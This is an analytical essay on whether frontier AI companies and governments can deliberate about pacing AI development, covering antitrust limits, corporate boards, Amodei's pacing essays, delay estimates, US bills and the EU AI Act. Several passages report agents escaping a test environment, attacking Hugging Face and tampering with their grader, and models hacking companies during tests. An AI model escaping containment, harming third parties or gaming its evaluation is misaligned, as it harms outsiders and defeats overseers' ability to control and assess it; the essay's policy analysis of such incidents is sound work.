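Frontier companies can postpone a training run without anyone's permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. They also know more about their own models than anyone else. If deliberating about transformative AI required only speed and knowledge, these companies would be best placed to do it. Critics reply that they answer to investors, race against rivals, may not lawfully agree with those rivals to slow down, and keep most of the evidence secret.

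### Investors, rivals and secrets

Directors of an American company owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but these duties leave a board more room to put safety ahead of profit than people often assume. Courts generally leave honest, informed business decisions alone, and a board can usually defend caution as protection against lawsuits and lost customers. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This lets a board slow down, but only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so people outside the company cannot use it to make the board do so.

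The need for money is probably a stronger constraint than the law. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record. Its prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Companies have some choice about how much of this pressure to accept. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because doing so amid growing safety concerns would be "ill-advised", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

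Competition between AI companies works like the prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each carries on regardless of what it expects its rival to do, because it could take the lead if the other slowed and would avoid falling behind if the other didn't. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies described the same pressure in a July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). When the Future of Life Institute asked all labs in 2023 to pause large training runs for six months, tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

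Dario Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" could plausibly spread practices such as a new safety test or published risk reports, which rivals can copy without falling behind. It is less likely to spread a practice that would reduce a company's lead by several months.

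Secrecy makes the dilemma worse, because a company cannot see whether its rivals have slowed down. Companies have good reasons to protect their models from theft, but the same protection keeps outsiders from checking their promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have let outside evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

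### What rivals may lawfully discuss

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own runs little risk because it has made no agreement. If rivals agree to slow down, a court judges the agreement in one of two ways. Under the "rule of reason", it weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", so the court condemns them without hearing the justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output.

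Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard an association of engineers argue that the association's ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition gives better results. A court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But Felstead doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

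Some lawyers are more hopeful. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end. He would defend it as an "ancillary restraint", a limit on competition that serves a wider, legitimate project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down when they could have proposed common safety protocols and let delayed releases follow from them. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views and a cautionary example. European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about $1 billion in fines.

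The practical limits, as Felstead and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describe them, are roughly these:

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each slows down on its own | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Share technical threats, model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defences | Low, if they leave out prices, costs, output and business plans |
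| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test can hold back another's product |
| Discuss release dates, training budgets or the pace of progress | High, because these are matters on which they compete |
| Sign an agreement to pause together | Highest, because a court may condemn it whatever its purpose |
| Obey a law that requires a pause | Little or none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

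A joint pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it formally, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating. But each of these steps would also help to prove in court that the companies have an illegal agreement.

It is less clear how far the law has held companies back. Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, and sought comments on new ones in 2026. Yet Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the head of the antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, offered in September to meet any frontier company with a concern and said that none had asked. OpenAI's policy chief said the same week that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

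By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials were wary, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspected the companies of wanting protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

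Paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September without waiting for the agencies to act. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely through public statements on a single day (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Favorable federal guidance might persuade a judge but could not stop such a suit, so companies that jointly decide how fast to develop AI face a real legal risk. A board can still ask whether its own company should stop, and American law generally protects rivals who jointly ask Congress to impose a slowdown on all of them.

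### The September essay and its replies

The statements at issue in the lawsuit began with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He did so because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because an incident at OpenAI in July had alarmed him. In that incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and agents also tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

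Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei admitted that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, such as mediation or a narrow antitrust waiver.
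3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

In the essay, Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By 2026, he thought a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The next day Altman disagreed with Amodei on one point, writing that companies could begin work on safety standards without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk, who sells Anthropic a great deal of data-centre capacity and whose company SpaceXAI competes with both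 Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote "Dario is right".

This exchange contained very little deliberation as defined here. The rivals endorsed a general aim within hours, and only Altman's second post gave a reason for departing from part of the plan. Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, so the deliberation may have happened there. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the whole idea, arguing that a company already has a strong incentive to fix its models' behaviour because customers will not buy a dangerous product. His argument applies to harms that customers notice and suffer themselves, but hardly to damage to third parties, which is what happened at Hugging Face.

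Dave Karpf, who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the plan still leaves the industry to regulate itself. In his reading, each proposal suits Anthropic, and Anthropic can revise any that gets in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Without a government requirement, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

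The bank comparison does seem to favour Karpf, because a supervisor can call on legal penalties, while a guest can be asked to leave by the company. His broader claim, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, goes too far. Amodei's essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and in June he had asked for a law under which officials could block Anthropic's own models. In his November essay he added that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The two men differ more on who should shape the rules. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape them at all, even if its leaders mean well.

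### Six weeks, or two to three days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out principles for a federal law and announced voluntary steps. Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, and use the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). As an experiment, when a model advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in the law.

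The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these steps would achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group models how AI speeds up AI research, then compares when AI would reach certain milestones with and without a given policy. One milestone is the full automation of AI research, and a later one is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the model produces a wide range of possible delays around the published median.

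Two to three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic postpones one large training run while the rest of its research goes on. Staff can keep running experiments, improving existing models and using those models to write code, and the postponed run can then start with better methods. A waiting period slows the feedback from one model to the next, and it does so every time the company finishes a better model. That explains why the 14-day rule looks more effective in Lifland's figures, although it is shorter:

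| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer waiting period has this effect only if it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. He also thinks the model's estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The figures come from a group that wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, and they depend on how much progress comes from pretraining, which outsiders cannot easily measure. But even if the result were ten times too low, the delay would give the world less than an extra month.

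Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because he compared them with the leads companies have over their competitors. He noted that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company may give up much of its lead while the world gains very little time. Neither figure measures whether Anthropic uses the six weeks for their stated purpose, making its next model safer.

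Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had told investors before the announcement, in its prospectus of 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company probably did move the date. But no outsider saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors like caution, though they evidently did not punish it.

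Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day rule hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI starts to improve itself. The waits would then total 12 weeks.

A larger gap concerns the option of stopping. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei doesn't say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei thinks it would be, his objection is to the lack of an agreement, and the next thing to discuss is how to get one. If he thinks it would not be, his case rests on the benefits of AI and the claim about safety,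 and he needs to argue for that claim in more detail.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

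The two accounts could both be true. A researcher can break a real confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who were not safety researchers.

For the test on dissent, the effect on colleagues matters almost as much as the motive. Less than four weeks earlier, Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Evaluators learn a lot by talking to staff, and employees who are unsure which conversations are safe will have fewer of them. OpenAI could publish what employees may tell an evaluator and let someone outside the management chain hear appeals, which would reduce that harm without conceding anything about the three cases.

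### Boards designed to resist investors

Both leading companies have tried to build a board that can consider more than profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The board had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, and it formally had the power to close the business.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public almost no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a sale of their shares was pending. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

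The episode only partly supports the common claim that investors will always defeat a nonprofit board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. They failed because staff and computing power could move to Microsoft, and because they had not explained their reasons to the people whose support they needed. Their decision surprised everyone, which shows that they had not deliberated very widely either.

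In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, according to AI Central. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained an unusual condition that requires the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model. These powers are wide, but almost the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so they would largely be overseeing themselves.

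Anthropic separated the roles more clearly. Under its October 2026 filing to go public, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment can change it.

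With this structure, Anthropic's leaders can hardly claim that shareholders would vote them out for being careful. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to fund the next data centre, but they cannot take over the board. The drawback is that a few trustees and seven founders hold the power, and people whose only stake is living with the results have no vote. The trust also has yet to face the kind of public conflict that OpenAI's board lost, and nobody can know whether its directors would overrule the founders on something important until they do.

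### Who wrote Claude's constitution

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the constitution that the company published for Claude in January 2026. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher on the staff, wrote significant parts, and their colleagues Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky also contributed. The company asked outside advisers and earlier Claude models for comments. The public had no part in the process, as Hélène Landemore objected, although Anthropic had earlier experimented with public input on a smaller set of rules.

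A few people draft most laws and most national constitutions, so a small team is not a fault in itself. But the steps that usually follow drafting are missing here. No legislature debated the text, no voters approved it, and Anthropic can amend it whenever it likes. Publication helps because critics can quote a rule and argue against it, but someone who thinks Claude should treat a political or religious question differently can only hope to persuade an Anthropic employee.

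### What the companies have given up

The best evidence that a company can deliberate comes from February 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Members of its safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing releases, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests, a decision he later called painful. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and the company released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes the episode, following a Bloomberg report. Anthropic deliberated in the sense that it delayed the release because of an internal objection and went ahead only after testing it, probably faster than a public body could have.

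AI companies have also accepted longer delays. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. He has also written that the company held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI also lost time to its pauses after the Hugging Face incident.

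Much of this evidence comes from chief executives, who may not mention commercial reasons for a delay. In every example, the company also only postponed its work, and either released the model later or intends to continue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing. His complaint is fair, because a company that pauses only when it chooses may not pause when the pressure is greatest.

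### Results on the six tests

The companies still fail to consider their options adequately, though they do better than they did before September 2026. Their leaders now discuss slowing down and propose laws that would bind their own companies. But they give only a few sentences to stopping, and little more to whether someone else should decide. It would be good evidence of improvement if a company published a board paper that made the best case for a long international pause and responded to it.

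AI companies pass on facts about their own models. They are worse at informing others about their rivals' progress, because rivals keep it secret, and about AI's effects on schools, courts or workplaces, because they know only what customers and outside researchers report.

The evidence on whether employees can dissent without being punished is mixed. Anthropic's safety staff changed a release in 2025 and, as far as anyone has reported, suffered no penalty. The October dismissals at OpenAI leave serious doubt about whether dissent is safe there, and employees have reason to be careful unless the company releases more of the record.

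The companies fail on representation. Nobody chose their trustees, founders or philosophers, however thoughtful they may be, to speak for the people their products affect. Changing a company's legal form does little to help, since each new form has only moved power among insiders.

AI companies can deliberate in the time available more easily than any other institution. A week of tests or a two-week pause fits well within the 34 weeks between the two AISI results.

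AI companies narrowly pass the test of whether deliberation has an effect, because their leaders' conclusions change training schedules and release dates. But each company can bind only itself, and antitrust law makes a joint commitment risky. Lifland estimates that the best-known decision of 2026 moved the arrival of dangerous capabilities by less than a week. A larger effect would require an authority that can bind all the companies.

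## Whether governments can deliberate

Unlike a company board, a government can order every AI company on its territory to slow down, and companies that obey take little antitrust risk. In 2026 the United States Congress considered many ways of using this authority on frontier AI but enacted none. The executive branch, however, gave the public few reasons for an order it sent Anthropic, which led the company to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer.

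### Three bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in what the regulator could consider.

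| Bill | Main sponsors | What the regulator could consider | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Companies' risk plans, incident reports and audits, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Whether to approve each advanced model for release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Whether models meet government standards, before internal use as well as release, and how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

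Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would mostly check that a company has a plan for severe risks and follows it. The July version also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The MONITOR Act is stricter because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. But like Amodei's aviation-style rules, it applies mainly at release and leaves a company's internal use of the model largely uncovered.

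The SAFE AI Act would close that gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and could require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. At the rate METR measured, AI capability on software tasks would grow about twentyfold in that time. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to order an emergency halt, so the delay matters most for pacing and liability.

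Other members of Congress have proposed not building the technology at all. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. It also calls for international agreements to stop other countries from building it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would change who decides, by requiring any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years, and to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). No frontier company is known to have put either option to its board.

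A bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a new model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could deploy the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects companies from officials who never answer, but it also means that an understaffed agency would approve models by default. If companies instead had to wait for a decision, they and their customers would bear the burden of government delays. Legislators ought to debate this detail openly, because it determines who bears the risk when the state cannot keep up.

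### Why none of them is law

Congress can draft AI legislation quickly, but moving it to a vote has been slow. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026 and introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split the draft up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and the FRONTIER Act was waiting for a hearing in another committee. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

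Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring the discussion together. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, replied that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that some incoming Democratic House chairs were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Separate committees have some value because members who know schools or banking will notice things that AI specialists miss. But with eight committees, nobody is responsible for asking how the whole country should respond.

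The second obstacle was preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Technology companies want a single national rulebook, and the June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. A letter of protest drew signatures from 203 state lawmakers. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a revision that would let states keep laws stronger than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte's name is not on the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Trahan changed her position, as deliberation requires, but she did so 16 days after an election that gave her party both chambers, so her stronger bargaining position could explain the change as well as a better argument could.

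President Trump is the third obstacle. He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and he has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats will need four Republicans. If everyone votes, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Bills that the current Congress has not passed lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of all three bills will almost certainly have to start again.

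### What the states passed

Three states have passed AI laws while Congress has not acted. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and tell the state about critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*. These laws are fairly modest, and none lets a state decide how fast AI should advance. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, which the leading companies were already doing voluntarily. But California can now penalize a company that breaks a published promise, and its law protects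 employees who report serious dangers.

The sponsors of these laws do not think the laws are enough. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The sponsors wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments currently act. This is good evidence for the speed premise, because legislators who have just passed a law have an incentive to say it works. Their remedy is weaker, because rivals who jointly agree to slow down run the highest antitrust risk, and a state legislator cannot grant an exemption from federal law. The sponsors said they did not see the framework as a replacement for government action, but in the meantime they were asking companies to make a decision that belongs to the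 public.

State legislators also face pressure from Washington. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, perhaps because of this opposition. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

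### Whether EU law covers an agent that escapes from a test

The European Union has a general law on AI, but officials and lawyers disagree about whether it covers several alarming incidents from 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January and could fine them up to 3% of annual sales.

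The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it commercially for the first time, for others to distribute or use. A model that breaks out of a test and attacks somebody has still not been supplied to a customer. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers therefore hold that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. They can also point to the exclusion's purpose, which is to let researchers provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without it being treated as a product defect.

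A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Act offers two ways to support this. The first is another sentence of Article 2(8), which says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent attacking real companies is operating in real-world conditions, but the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

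The second way is Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise from a model's development. On this reading, the company violated the Act by failing to foresee and contain the escape. People familiar with the Commission's plans described much the same theory to Bloomberg, as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 applies only to models the Act already covers. The Commission has a good case if the model that escaped was on sale in Europe, but the companies have the better reading of the text if it was an unreleased prototype. OpenAI's agent used two models, at least one of them an internal prototype, so the outcome may depend on what the other model did.

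This dispute is evidence for the narrowness premise. Legislators who think of AI as a product tend to regulate it from the point of sale, which left a gap before then, when the most dangerous experiments take place. But European officials noticed the gap and are trying to close it within months. Both companies also briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If judges reject the Commission's interpretation, the Parliament and member states will have to amend the law, which would probably take more than a year.

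### The June order against Anthropic's models

The American executive branch had no such trouble with categories in June 2026, because it used a law broad enough to reach almost any technology. The sequence was as follows:

- March: the Defense Department labels Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary system for companies to show new models to the government before release.
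- 9 June: Anthropic launches Fable 5 to the public.
- 12 June: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic disables both models for everyone.
- 30 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tells Anthropic that it no longer needs a licence.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide.

The legal basis was export control, which the government normally uses to keep weapons and advanced technology away from rivals. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign nationals wherever they lived, including Anthropic's employees, as DW reported. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos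 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Lutnick's letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for exports and deemed exports, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

A government can impose export controls quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most court review and from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and consider comments. An agency would normally have to give reasons and answer objections at these steps. Ten days earlier, Trump's executive order had stated that its voluntary system did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The Commerce Department could reply that it was using a different law, but a company that had read the order would hardly have expected a licence requirement that month.

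Anthropic said that the government had not given it specific details of the security concern, according to Dawn's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 models after US order* (2026). In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, representatives from both parties asked the Commerce Department what standards and evidence it had used. In August, five Democratic senators were still asking which officials were responsible for judging a model's risks, and under which laws (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Because the government published no reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a response to a new technical finding or was related to the March label.

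Lutnick said that after the order, the government spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department dropped the requirement once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. From outside, this looks like bargaining, although officials may also have learned something that changed their view of the danger.

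Acting quickly can be justified when a model might give attackers a serious advantage, because a government that waits for public comments would act too late. This order was also easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended. Its main fault was that the review afterwards was private too. An emergency order could take effect within a day but expire after 30 days unless officials published their reasons, with secret details removed, and a court or congressional committee confirmed it. The government would then have to deliberate to keep the order in force.

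The administration's other work on AI was not much more open. In July the White House sent its draft standards to the frontier companies for comment, but it had not published a draft by the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues' July roundup. In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord consisting largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. A White House group, the SI Force, later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, so companies apparently already need the government's approval in practice, but they have no public standard for how to get it.

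### The request about cryptography

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that their models found. On 5 December they published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

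This case is harder to judge than the June order because secrecy has a better justification. Publishing the weaknesses might help criminals read private messages before engineers could replace the vulnerable systems. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA also urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards. The two requests are compatible, since an agency can want systems upgraded quickly and also want fewer people looking for weaknesses in the old ones.

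The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it may sometimes benefit from a weakness that everyone else would want fixed. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Without independent experts, the discussion would include only the NSA, which has an interest in secrecy, and two companies that have an interest in continuing the research. A small group of independent cryptographers with security clearances could examine the evidence and publish a recommendation that leaves out the dangerous details.

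### What bodies between states may decide

An agreement between the United States and China would matter most for pacing. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as Beijing believing that an escaped American AI agent's attack on a Chinese power company was ordered by Washington. Neither the dialogue nor the channel has any announced power to limit what companies build.

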